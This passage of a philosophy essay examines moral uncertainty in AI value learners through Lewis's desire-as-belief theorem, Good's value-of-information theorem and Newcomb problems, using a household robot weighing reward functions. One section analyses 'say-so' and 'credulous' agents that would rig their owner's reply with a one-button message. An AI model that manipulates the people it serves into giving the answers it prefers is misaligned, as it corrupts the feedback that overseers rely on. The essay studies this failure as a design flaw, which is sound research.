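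An agent can avoid comparing theories by always following the one in which it has the highest credence. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent takes seriously. This can happen when an agent learns between choices. Suppose theory 1 ranks a above b by 1, theory 2 ranks b above a by 10, and the agent, with credence 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2, picks a. Evidence then reverses the two credences. The agent next picks c over d, because theory 2 ranks c above d by 1, although theory 1 ranks d above c by 10. Under each theory, the agent has gained 1 and lost 10, so choosing b and then d would have been better by 9.

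Any fixed exchange rate prevents this. Let one unit of theory 2 be worth m units of theory 1. The agent picks a only if m is below 0.15, and c only if m is above about 6.7, so it never picks both. A designer who thinks every exchange rate is arbitrary still has a reason to choose one and keep it.

Nissan-Rozen draws a different lesson in *Against moral hedging* (2015), where he offers a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and blames the assumption that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories. His doctoral thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (2011), is one of the few works to connect Lewis's argument with choice under moral uncertainty. He concludes there that an agent should use only credences in comparative judgements, such as "a is morally better than b", and not degrees of value.

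An agent that acted on the more probable judgement would ignore the stakes, and its judgements might also be cyclic. If it divides its credence equally among three theories, which rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then it has credence 2/3 in each of three claims: a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. Nissan-Rozen's own attempt to develop the approach led to a triviality result. He concludes that reasoning one's way to a complete moral theory is very difficult, if not impossible.

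### From a theory's numbers to the agent's desires

Even with all the units fixed, an agent could be certain that keeping a promise scores 10 on the correct theory and have no desire to keep it. To get from credences to choices, it needs a principle linking the theory's numbers to its own desires. The usual principle is that, given that A is good to degree i, a rational agent desires A to degree i. With this principle, the robot's credences about what its owner wants yield its desire of 4 for tidying.

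The principle also fixes the exchange rate, because it makes a point on theory 1 count for as much desire as a point on theory 2. In *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?*, Nissan-Rozen argues that several philosophers have implicitly adopted the principle in writing about moral uncertainty, where it doesn't hold, although it holds trivially in some other contexts. It seems to hold trivially for a reward table, at least for complete histories, because the pair construction defines the value of a history h, given that R is right, as R(h). Designers who write such a table have therefore chosen an exchange rate, perhaps without noticing.

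Lewis never discussed expected choiceworthiness, but his argument bears on it. Group the theories by the value they give A, and write A°ᵢ for the proposition that A is good to degree i. The sum becomes

EC(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × C(A°ᵢ)

Bradley and Stefánsson use the name "generalized desire-as-belief thesis" for the claim that V(A) equals this sum. They report that Lewis argued against it in 1988 much as he argued against the two-grade version. The weights in the sum are unconditional credences, so if doing A would be evidence about which theory is right, learning A changes the sum and Invariance fails. The robot's formula avoids this by using C(T given A) as the weights.

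The difference between conditional and unconditional credences hardly matters for fundamental moral theories, since tidying a desk is no evidence for utilitarianism. It can matter when the hypotheses are about an owner, and designers must then choose the zero point of each hypothesis's value scale as well as its unit. If the robot's credence in hypothesis 2 is 0.4 given act a and 0.5 given act b, adding 100 to all of that hypothesis's values raises the expected value of a by 40 and that of b by 50.

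### Whose desires?

Makins thinks the rule starts from the wrong question. Instead of asking how much value a theory assigns to an option, he would have the agent ask "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?" The quantity to maximize is then

ED(A) = the sum, over all theories T, of C(T) × d(A given T)

where d is a single function that measures the agent's own desires. These need not match the theory's numbers. Makins holds that people strike a compromise between morality and self-interest, and that instrumental rationality, which concerns suiting means to ends, doesn't require anyone to care about morality alone.

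This lets the agent take account of theories that don't assign numerical values to acts, such as the Ten Commandments, which forbid false witness. In one of Makins's examples, someone must decide whether to tell a friend the truth about his terrible singing. Say she has credence 0.7 that she should do whatever makes him happiest and 0.3 that lying is absolutely forbidden. She can imagine that the prohibition is correct and consider how much she would then want to be honest. If she would want that twice as much as she would want to spare his feelings if the other view were correct, honesty gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the comforting lie gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she lies.

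The proposal also deals with *swamping*, in which a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false determines the choice because its stakes are so high. At a credence of one in a million, theory 2 determines the choice once k passes about a million. Makins's agent need not care a million times as much just because a theory contains a number that large. He concedes that swamping returns if moral judgements necessarily bring overriding motivation, but points out that anyone who believes this should hardly mind if a high-stakes moral view determines what they do.

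Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is the standpoint from which someone evaluates things, so one can compare two options under the same supposition but not options under different suppositions. Makins replies that people compare beliefs across suppositions all the time. For example, it makes sense to ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. This reply seems right for people, who have a single set of desires to consult under each supposition.

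A robot built from a reward table has only the desires its designers give it, so someone has to specify d. If the designers base d on how much they would care themselves, the robot acts on their compromise between morality and self-interest. If it learns d from its owner, it acts on hers, and an owner who would care little about animals whichever theory were true gets a robot that gives animals little weight. A person might discover her own k by reflection, because it is a psychological fact about her, but the robot's k is still a number that someone chose or that the robot inferred from someone else. A system that gets its dispositions from training is a harder case. Engineers could perhaps measure how its choices shift when it supposes one theory or another, but they would be measuring dispositions that the training produced.

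Makins is deliberately permissive about how much an agent should care which moral theory is true. He doesn't count an agent as instrumentally irrational if its desires stay nearly the same whichever theory it supposes true, though he allows that others may criticize it on moral grounds. This is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but an engineer can't rely on it to keep a robot from ignoring ethics.

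### When the average doesn't exist

Côté (2023) raises a more basic difficulty in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. He shows that expected choiceworthiness is undefined given only what he calls reasonable and extremely minimal ways of defining a moral theory. He also claims that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must generate pathological results. This claim would apply to Makins's proposal too.

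A weighted average over infinitely many theories can fail to exist even when every theory assigns a finite value. Suppose an agent has credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in an endless list of theories, which value an option at 2, −4, 8 and so on. Each credence multiplied by its value is then 1 or −1, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A robot with a short list of reward functions avoids this problem, because a finite sum of finite numbers always has a value. The risk is greater for a machine meant to remain open to every moral theory. Its designers can shorten the list only by permanently ruling out some theories.

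### Should moral uncertainty guide choice at all?

Hedden doubts that anyone needs such a rule. He accepts that what you ought to do can depend on your uncertainty about the facts, as when you don't know whether the pills you're about to give a friend are painkillers or rat poison. Expected choiceworthiness requires another sense of "ought" that also depends on your moral credences, and he tentatively suggests that this sense has no important role in ethics. He also argues that some theories can't be put in the form the rule requires, such as those that distinguish acts beyond the call of duty from acts that are merely permissible.

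Brian Weatherson reached a similar conclusion in 2014, with an argument that Sepielli sets out and answers in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*. Carla is baking a cake and thinks the powder she is about to add is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. Martha thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson accepts that Carla would in some sense do wrong to add the powder, even if it turned out to be sweetener. But he thinks Martha would do wrong to eat a steak only if eating meat really is wrong. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so only a concern for morality as such could make her refuse. Weatherson thinks that is the wrong sort of motive. He cites Michael Smith's view that good people care about honesty, justice and their friends, and that caring only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, is a fetish.

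Weatherson compares Martha with Bob, who is fairly sure that visiting an art gallery would do him no particular good but gives slight credence to a theory on which appreciating art is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks this gives Bob no reason to go. MacAskill and Ord can't easily accept that verdict, because they intend their account in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* to cover uncertainty about self-interest as well as morality.

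Sepielli replies that Martha can be moved by concern for the cow itself. If she has credence 0.5 that animal suffering matters, she may care about it somewhat, though less than if she were certain. Smith himself thinks that the force of a moral judgement depends on how confident the person is, and that acting on an uncertain judgement is no more fetishistic than acting on a certain one. Sepielli adds that concern for rightness isn't obviously bad, and that a bad motive for following a norm wouldn't show the norm to be false.

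That last reply matters most for a machine, because the same term, 0.4 × k, enters its sum whether we describe it as caring about cows or about rightness. Much of the dispute also doesn't apply to the household robot. What its owner wants is an ordinary fact about the world, so the robot is in Carla's position, and neither Hedden nor Weatherson objects to letting that kind of uncertainty guide action. Their objection applies to a machine with credences in utilitarianism and its rivals. But the designers of such a machine still have to build in some rule, and they can't use "act on the true theory" if they don't know which theory is true.

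### Moral uncertainty in machines

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tried to build such agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained agents in simple simulated environments, dividing credence among several ethical theories, and found that the uncertainty could curb extreme behaviour caused by commitment to a single theory. They had no principled exchange rate either. One of their methods, variance normalization, rescales the theories so that the values on each have the same variance. Gustafsson lists variance normalization among the approaches that can lead an agent into a series of choices that is worse according to every theory.

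A developer can also instruct a language model to keep an open mind about ethics. This may make its answers more careful, but it doesn't by itself give the model credences that drive its choices. One way to test for such credences is to see whether the model's choice changes when the stakes according to one moral theory pass a certain point, and whether that point moves as the model gets new evidence.

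Another check is whether the system will give anything up to find out which view is right. If the household robot has credence 0.6 that the owner wants the desk tidied, tidying is worth 4 to it. If it could ask first, it would tidy only when the answer was yes, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it would give up as much as 2 to ask. A machine whose designers had combined the two reward functions into a fixed one, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, would also value tidying at 4, but it would gain nothing by asking.

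## Letting evidence change preferences without incoherence

The household robot will give something up to get an answer because the answer may change which act it prefers. A designer can let evidence change the robot's preferences between acts, although Lewis's theorem makes such changes look suspect. The value of each pair of a history and a reward function has to stay fixed.

Suppose the robot has time for one job before its owner gets home. Act a is cooking dinner and act b is weeding the garden. If reward function R1 is right, the owner wants dinner, so a scores 10 and b scores 0. If R2 is right, the owner has already eaten and wants the garden weeded, so a scores 0 and b scores 6. The robot has credence 1/2 in each, and neither the act of asking nor its choice of job is evidence about which is right.

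If the robot acts at once, a is worth 5 and b is worth 3, so it cooks. If it asks first and the owner always answers truthfully, it will cook on hearing "R1" and score 10, or weed on hearing "R2" and score 6. Before asking, it expects the average of these, 8, so it would give up as much as 3 to ask.

When the robot hears "R2", it goes from preferring a to preferring b. The switch happens when its credence in R1 drops below 3/8. This change is consistent with its earlier plan, since before it asked, the robot already preferred to weed if the answer was "R2".

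### Good's theorem

The gain of 3 is an instance of a general result. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. For example, the horse Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and many others. Both are correct on the theory of probability Ayer was criticizing, so it is unclear why a bettor should use the one based on more evidence.

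The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a 1967 note by proving that, for an agent who maximizes expected utility, making a free observation before choosing is never worse in expectation than choosing at once, and is better if the observation might change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds close forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

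The robot example shows how the proof works. Each figure in the first two rows below is the credence in a case multiplied by the score in that case.

| | Owner says "R1" | Owner says "R2" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cook (a)** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Weed (b)** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Better act in each column** | 5 | 3 | 8 |

An agent that acts at once has to choose one row for both columns. An agent that asks first can choose a row separately in each column. Choosing separately can't come out worse, because the agent is free to choose the same row every time. In general, for each act A and possible answer E, let

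g(A, E) = the sum, over all hypotheses H, of C(H and E) × (the utility of A if H is true)

The value of acting at once is the largest total that any single act achieves when g(A, E) is summed over the answers. The value of asking first is the sum of the largest g(A, E) for each answer. The two are equal only when one act is best whatever the answer. Good had ordinary factual hypotheses in mind, but applying his theorem to reward functions is only a small further step, because the proof works for any hypotheses that have credences, provided that the utilities share a scale.

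The proof rests on several assumptions, some of which Skyrms identifies in *The Value of Knowledge*. Making the observation must not change the facts on which the success of the acts depends. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry, because the match can't be used again. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on what it observes and then choose the best act. A "compulsive loser", who conditionalizes correctly but then picks the worst act, has no reason to make the observation. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, also assumes that the agent's basic desires stay the same. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that the possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true.

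Good also worked in Leonard Savage's decision theory, where the weights in the average don't depend on the act. Skyrms points out that the theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory, because there the choice to look can be bad news. The robot follows Jeffrey's theory, so the theorem applies to it here only because neither asking nor choosing a job is evidence about what its owner wants.

### Agents that avoid or force the answer

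The robot described so far, which I will call the *pair agent*, takes the expectation over pairs and models its evidence correctly. Suppose it can also force an answer by sending its owner a message with a single reply button marked "R1". The owner will press the button whichever reward function is right, so the pair agent learns nothing from the reply and its credence in R1 stays at 1/2. It then cooks, for an expected 5, which is the same as acting at once and 3 less than it would expect from getting a truthful answer.

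The *frozen agent* judges every plan by today's average reward, on which cooking scores 5 and weeding scores 3. After an answer, however, it will recompute the average and act on the new one, so it will cook if the owner says "R1" and weed if the owner says "R2". Judged by today's average, asking is therefore worth 4 and acting at once is worth 5, so the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to avoid hearing the truth.

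The frozen agent breaks the assumption that desires stay the same. By its present standards, its later self is a milder version of the compulsive loser, who gets good information and then does the wrong thing. An engineer could accidentally build a frozen agent by letting a system plan several steps ahead with its current reward estimate while another part of the software keeps revising that estimate.

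The *say-so agent*'s objective is defined by the owner's answer. If the owner says "R1", then cooking scores 10, even if "R1" was the only button on the screen. A truthful exchange is worth 8 to this agent, but forcing "R1" is worth 10, so it would give up as much as 2 to send the one-button message. Sending that message changes the objective the agent was supposed to be checking. The agent forces "R1" rather than "R2" only because cooking scores 10 under R1 and weeding scores 6 under R2. If the designer doubled the unit of R2, weeding would score 12 and the agent would force "R2" instead. If the candidate objectives are moral theories, then, which answer such an agent manipulates people into giving could depend on an exchange rate that no evidence can settle.

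The *credulous agent* has a sound objective and a bad model of its evidence. As with the pair agent, R1 is right only if the owner wants dinner, but the credulous agent treats every reply as truthful, even one it forced. It expects a score of 10 from forcing the reply "R1", becomes certain of R1 when the reply arrives, and cooks. Half the time the owner wanted the garden weeded, so its average score is 5. Good named his note *On the Principle of Total Evidence* after Rudolf Carnap's rule that one should use all of one's available evidence. The credulous agent breaks that rule because it knows how it got the reply but updates only on the reply's content.

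| Agent | Truthful asking is worth | Forcing "R1" is worth | What it does | Average score by the owner's real wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair** | 8 | 5 | asks | 8 |
| **Frozen** | 4 | 5 | acts at once | 5 |
| **Say-so** | 8 | 10 | forces "R1" | 5 |
| **Credulous** | 8 | 10 | forces "R1" | 5 |

Only the pair agent does better than it would have done with nobody to ask.

Skyrms gives a condition that the credulous agent violates. Before a genuine learning experience, your credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences you expect to reach. For example, if you knew your credence would end up at 0.9, it should be 0.9 already. When the pair agent is about to ask, its credence in R1 is 1/2, and it expects that credence to go to 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages to 1/2. The credulous agent's credence is also 1/2, but once it plans to force the reply, it is sure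 that its credence will rise to 1.

The frozen agent passes this test but fails a similar one for values. Today it rates asking at 4, even though after a truthful answer it will rate its prospects at either 10 or 6, which average 8.

The say-so agent passes both tests. If it forces "R1", then R1 will be the right reward function by its own definition, and it predicts this correctly. Its learning process is *riggable*, meaning the agent can shift the expected result by its choice of policy, but its beliefs and desires are still coherent. A designer who checks only for coherence will therefore miss this problem. The say-so agent differs from the credulous agent in how it responds to correction. If an engineer fixes the credulous agent's model of one-button messages, it turns into the pair agent, but the say-so agent's model is already right, so the engineer has nothing to fix there.

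### When free evidence does harm

Good's assumptions can also fail in less obvious ways. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of sixty directions. You can reliably tell where it points only to within one place. If it points to 53, you learn only that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. So looking makes you think the number is probably even whenever it is odd, and probably odd whenever it is even. Suppose you can buy a bet on "odd" or on "even" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays a dollar. You would buy neither bet without looking, but if you look, you are sure to buy the one that loses.

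The example works only if you can't tell exactly what your evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether this can happen. The example seems less of a threat to a machine that logs its exact sensor readings and conditionalizes on them, since the possible readings are mutually exclusive.

Schwarz gives a more everyday example. You would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and someone offers to tell you first who the villain is. The information is free, but it would spoil the novel. Similarly, a robot that asks its owner whether she would like a surprise dinner spoils the surprise.

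Designers may also be tempted to make a machine more cautious than expected value allows, and this too can give it a reason to avoid evidence. Ahmed and Salow use a lottery with a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, nothing on ticket 1 and $1 million on the rest. The same people often prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 to one that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, when the other tickets pay nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have both preferences.

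Suppose that, before each choice, they could find out for free whether the winning ticket is number 11 or lower. If it is, the two choices become identical, so in one of them they must now be willing to take an option they rejected beforehand. If it isn't, the options within each choice pay the same. So in at least one of the two choices, the information can only do harm by their present standards, and they might pay a dollar not to have it. Ahmed and Salow don't claim that such caution is irrational. But someone who builds it into a machine can no longer rely on Good's theorem to ensure that the machine will choose to learn.

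Instead of "look before you leap", they recommend making one's act depend on the true answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. The robot would then choose among four policies: always cook (worth 5), always weed (3), do whichever job the owner wants (8), or do the other one (0). Having all four available can't leave the robot worse off, since they include the two policies that ignore the answer. The robot needn't learn the answer, because the owner could set a switch that selects the job.

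### The value of moral information

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord extend this reasoning to ethics. They define *moral information* as anything that ought to change someone's credence in a fundamental moral claim, whether an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision one would make with it, minus that of the decision one would make without it.

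The main example is a foundation with 10 million dollars to give away. The money could buy 100,000 years of healthy human life through malaria prevention, or move 380 million hens out of battery cages for about a year each through campaigns against the cages. The foundation's leader has credence 0.99 that moving the hens has no value and 0.01 that each hen's improved year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are then worth 38,000 human years in expectation, so malaria prevention wins. But if she could learn which view is true, there is a 1 per cent chance she would find that the campaigns are worth 3.8 million human years, 3.7 million more than malaria prevention. Knowing the answer for certain is therefore worth 37,000 human years in expectation. Malaria prevention buys a human year for 100 dollars, so she should be willing to pay up to 3.7 million dollars for the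 answer.

Real moral inquiry is less reliable than that. If the leader thinks the weight of philosophical argument favours the right answer 90 per cent of the time, consulting it is worth about 2.3 million dollars. At 75 per cent, it is worth about 300,000 dollars. At 70 per cent, it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever the philosophers concluded. Asking is also worth less to the robot if its owner makes mistakes. If the owner's answer is right with probability r, asking first is worth 8r when r is above 5/8. Below that, the robot would cook after either answer, so it has no reason to ask.

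These calculations depend on the exchange rate between theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord stipulate that a healthy human year has the same value under both of the leader's moral views. In the robot's case, if weeding scored k on R2, with k no more than 10, a truthful answer would be worth k/2. Whoever sets a machine's exchange rate therefore also determines how much it will give up to find out which theory is right.

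The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that people who change their moral views may be showing overconfidence rather than learning anything. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that people probably often overreact to new moral considerations, but add that conformity and self-interest make people slower to change their minds than they should be. For a machine, the force of the objection depends on how it models arguments. If it would find an argument equally convincing whether or not the conclusion was true, being convinced is no evidence for the conclusion, and a machine that updates on it makes the credulous agent's mistake.

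However, Good's theorem doesn't require moral evidence to look like an observation. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the theorem to Jeffrey conditionalization, the rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Skyrms argues that the theorem holds even for someone who only sits and thinks, as long as she meets the condition that the credulous agent fails.

### What a possible world has to record

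Moral learning by conditionalization goes wrong if the designer describes the possibilities in too little detail. Weatherson, who thinks moral uncertainty shouldn't guide action, had believed that Lewis's theorem showed the opposing view to be incoherent. In *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief* (2018), he says he was wrong about the theorem, and he repeats this in the abstract of a later talk, *Desire as Belief and Moral Newcomb Problems* (2019). But he found a puzzle about what the possible worlds contain for an agent whose moral uncertainty guides its actions.

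Suppose an agent considers four possible worlds, which differ in whether some proposition T is true and whether the world is good, and gives each a credence of 1/4. She then hears an argument that convinces her that it would be good if T were true. This rules out the world where T is true and things are bad. Conditionalizing raises her credence in each of the other three to 1/3, and T is true in only one of them, so her credence in T falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But an argument that a bypass would be good, for example, is no reason to think the council is less likely to build it.

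The problem arises because the worlds where T is false don't specify how good things would have been if T had been true, so the argument can't count against any of those worlds. One response is that people don't learn moral claims by conditionalization. Weatherson notes that this makes it only a little harder to regard the agent's moral credences as beliefs, because beliefs about who or where one is don't follow conditionalization either.

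His other repair is to include in each world a full evaluation rule, which assigns a grade to every possible set of facts. Two sets of facts and two grades allow four rules. Pairing each rule with each set of facts gives eight worlds, each with a credence of 1/8. The argument now excludes the two rules on which T would be bad, both where T is true and where it is false. That leaves two worlds with T and two without, so the agent's credence in T stays at 1/2.

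The robot's pairs already have this form, because a reward function scores every history, including those that don't happen. If the owner says that cooking would score 10, the robot rules out R2 and so learns that weeding would score 0. Suppose instead that each possibility specified only the job done and the score it received, and that the robot gave equal credence to cooking for 10, cooking for 0, weeding for 6 and weeding for 0. The owner's remark would then rule out only cooking for 0. The robot would still value weeding at 3, and the evidence in favor of cooking would lower its credence that it was going to cook from 1/2 to 1/3.

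Under Weatherson's repair, among the worlds where T is true, the grade that a rule gives to T's being false does not affect how much the agent wants anything that might happen. Two agents could therefore differ about those grades and still be disposed to make all the same choices. This is awkward for functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by what they do, and Weatherson himself leans towards functionalism. He adds that nobody has found a dynamically consistent way to translate the richer model into classical decision theory, though he regards this as only a potential drawback.

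An engineer who can read a machine's stored credences need not worry much about functionalism. The extra grades also determine how the machine will respond when somebody tells it that it would be good for T to be false. But someone who has to infer a machine's values from its choices can't recover those grades, since two machines that have chosen alike so far may respond differently to the next moral argument they are given.

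## Checking whether the agent's acts are evidence about what is good

The robot's choice between cooking and weeding was no evidence about what its owner wanted, but only because the example assumed so. In a real system, a designer would have to check. The assumption is Lewis's Independence applied to acts. With several reward functions, it becomes a condition on every available act A and every candidate R:

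C(R given A) = C(R)

Dewey's value learner bases its credences about the right utility function on a record of what it has observed and done. A designer can therefore test whether an act counts as evidence about what is good by adding the act to the record without any new observation and checking whether the credences change. Asking the owner a question passes the test if the robot's credences change only when the answer arrives, but cooking fails if the robot treats the mere fact that it cooked as a sign that the owner wanted dinner.

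If every act passes, weighting the reward functions by C(R) gives the agent the same result as weighting them by C(R given A). If some act fails, the two weightings can lead the agent to choose different acts, so the designer has to decide which weighting to use.

### Two ways to weigh an act

Evidential and causal decision theory both rank acts by a weighted average of the values of possible outcomes, but they use different weights. Evidential decision theory, of which Jeffrey's is the standard version, uses credences conditional on the act, so an act gains value by being a sign of good things. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The two disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she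 expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box is a sign that the million is there, so evidential decision theory favours it. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking both always gets you a thousand dollars more.

Oddie (2001), in *Hume, the BAD Paradox, and Value Realism*, had already claimed that the conflict between desire and belief about the good is a version of Newcomb's problem. Weatherson illustrates the connection with an example. Hero must choose between act A, act B and some less attractive options. We think A is as likely to be good as not, and B is very probably good. But Hero is an excellent judge of acts like A, so if she does A, we will be certain that it is good. She has no special skill at judging acts like B.

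| | Credence that the act is good | Credence that it is good, given that Hero does it |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **B** | 0.9 | 0.9 |

We should hope that Hero does A, since she will then certainly have done something good. It is less clear what she should do if she knows this herself. Weatherson thinks it would be very weird for her to choose A because choosing it would be evidence that it is good. If she chose for that reason, she wouldn't be exercising the judgement that made her an expert, and her choice would no longer be evidence that A is good.

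So people who think moral uncertainty should guide choice can choose between two rules. The evidential rule maximizes C(A° given A) and selects A, while the causal rule maximizes C(A°) and selects B. Weatherson calls cases like this "moral Newcomb problems" and says it isn't obvious which choice is right. He leans towards the evidential rule, but because he opposes both rules, he doubts his intuitions count for much.

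When an agent predicts its own behaviour, the causal rule's choice can depend awkwardly on that prediction. Suppose Hero's credence that she will do A is 0.2 and her overall credence in A° is 0.5. If she is certain that A is good given that she does it, her credence that A is good given that she doesn't must be 0.375. If she grows more confident that she will do A while both conditional credences stay the same, her credence in A° rises, passing 0.9 once she is about 84 per cent sure of doing A. The causal rule therefore selects B if she expects not to do A, and A if she is sure enough that she will.

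Weatherson argues that Lewis's proof mixes the two readings. Desire-as-belief sets V(A) equal to C(A°), which ranks B above A, as the causal rule does. But the proof also relies on Jeffrey's averaging rule, which is the evidential way of calculating value. Someone who prefers the evidential rule rejects the equation, and someone who prefers the causal rule rejects the averaging, so neither has to accept the proof. Weatherson admits that he hasn't yet found a good way to define A° in a causal model. His reply for the evidential rule doesn't need that definition, because it is desire as conditional belief, which Lewis himself allowed as a way out.

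### Whether causal decision theory rescues desire-as-belief

Lewis accepted causal decision theory as an account of choice but not of desire. *Supposition and Choice* quotes his example of an act that would serve your ends but would also be evidence that you are predestined to some dreadful misfortune. He says you should perform it, because you can't change your destiny, but you don't desire to perform it, because you want good news.

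Byrne and Hájek argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that a causal theory may let desire-as-belief escape Lewis's theorem. They object to separating desire from choice like this. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, agrees that there is something odd about desiring A all things considered, being able to bring A about, and yet rationally bringing about the opposite.

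*Supposition and Choice* proves that the escape works for one kind of causal theory. Conditionalizing on A removes all credence from worlds where A is false and rescales the rest. *Imaging* on A instead moves the credence of each world where A is false to the nearest world where A is true. Let A° be the proposition that is true at exactly those worlds whose nearest A-world is good. After imaging on A, the total credence in good A-worlds equals the original credence in A°, written C(A°). If good worlds are worth 1 and all others 0, the causal value of A is therefore C(A°).

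In the bypass example, Lewis's Invariance premise fails, but desire-as-belief holds both before and after the vote. After the gossip, the resident gives credence 1/3 each to a good bypass that the council builds, a bad one that it builds, and a good one that it drops. Imaging on "the council builds it" moves the credence in the third possibility to the first, so the causal value of the bypass is 2/3, the same as her credence that it would be good. When the council votes to build, she conditionalizes and both figures fall to 1/2.

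Williams replies that the rescue works only for imaging. He reruns Lewis's proof with causal supposition in place of learning. Supposing A twice is the same as supposing it once, so supposing A doesn't change A's causal value. By desire-as-belief, it can't change the credence that A is good either, which is a causal form of Independence.

Whether this leads to a contradiction depends on how the theory defines supposition. One common version of causal decision theory divides the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, which state how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, and conditionalizes on the act within each. For an agent that is certain of one hypothesis, causal supposition is the same as conditionalization, so learning "A or A°" violates Independence as before. Another version uses objective chances as weights, and Williams derives a similar contradiction for that version.

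Williams rejects imaging because it can ignore risks. Suppose you get one sweet for refusing to play a devil's game. If you play, you toss a fair coin a great many times, and you get two sweets unless it lands heads every time, in which case you go to hell. On some theories of conditionals, including one that Williams has defended, it is true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time if you played. Imaging then gives hell no weight and favours playing, even though you know that hell has some chance. Designers wouldn't want a machine to reason about disasters this way. Williams grants that the example depends on those theories, but he thinks similar objections are inevitable unless imaging agrees with the expected chances.

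His argument about dependency hypotheses seems weaker when we apply it to value learners, which he doesn't discuss. Nothing the household robot does changes which reward function is right, so a causal designer would make the reward function part of the dependency hypothesis. A robot that was certain of the hypothesis would then already know what its owner wants, and Lewis's proof needs an agent that is still unsure. For a robot like this, the causal value of an act is

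U(A) = the sum, over all R, of C(R) × (the sum, over all h, of C(h given A and R) × R(h))

The pair formula gives the same result except that C(R given A) replaces C(R), so the two results are equal whenever the act passes the Independence test.

### When beliefs about facts depend on beliefs about value

Both formulas condition the credence in each history on R as well as on the act. Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* shows what goes wrong without conditioning on R. Heloise is an ethics professor with credence 1/2 in each of two theories. An honest angel who knows what is good gives her a box and tells her that opening it will do something good. She shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two rare creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. On theory 1, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory 2, these values are swapped. So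 the box holds an azzip if theory 1 is right and a buzzip if theory 2 is right.

Heloise should open the box. But she gives each creature a credence of 1/2, so if she calculates the expected value of opening it on each theory separately, she gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 both times. Averaging over the theories gives −0.5 again, and she leaves the box shut. If an equally honest and well-informed devil brings a box and tells her that opening it will do something bad, she also gets −0.5. Her credences about the creatures and about the theories are the same in both cases, and the calculation leaves out how the creatures and theories are connected.

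Podgorski's remedy is to calculate an act's value under each theory using one's credences about the facts conditional on that theory. Opening the angel's box is then worth 1 on both theories, and opening the devil's is worth −2. His corrected version of expected choiceworthiness has the same form as the causal formula above. The pair formula also gives the right answers here, because it uses credences in whole pairs of a history and a reward function.

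Podgorski writes about people, but engineers could easily build the same fault into a robot. Suppose the owner has left a sealed grocery bag containing whatever she wants for dinner, either fish or pasta. Cooking the food she wants scores 1 and cooking the other scores −2. One component of the software predicts what is in the bag, another assigns credences to what she wants, and the planner treats the two as independent. If all the credences are 1/2, the robot values cooking the contents at −0.5 and does nothing. But the contents depend on what she wants, and such dependence is normal for a value learner, since what people want affects what they do. In one of Podgorski's more ordinary examples, your wise friend Ulrikke spends her Saturdays volunteering for the cause she judges worthiest, so your guess about where she is depends on which cause you think is worthiest.

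Podgorski also uses the boxes against philosophers such as Weatherson and Hedden, who think only factual uncertainty should guide choice. Heloise has the same credences about what is in the angel's box as about what is in the devil's, so if only those credences guide her choice, she must treat the boxes alike. His opponents could repeat the charge of fetishism and say concern about suffering should make her wary of both. Podgorski answers that we can restate the case in terms of fairness or loyalty, and few people would call caring about those a fetish.

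His opponents could also have her use her credences conditional on whichever theory is true. Podgorski objects with a story about Huck, who is confident that property rights are inviolable, and Tom, who is confident of hedonistic utilitarianism, which the story assumes is true. Tom suggests stealing a book that both believe contains all the moral truths. He will be pleased if the book supports his view and go on a rampage if it contradicts it. Huck expects the rampage. But conditional on the true theory, the book would support Tom's view, so the rule recommends that Huck steal it, even though he expects the theft to be wrong and to cause misery. Podgorski doubts that we could even make sense of Huck doing so. A designer also couldn't use the rule without knowing which theory is true.

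### An agent's own inclinations

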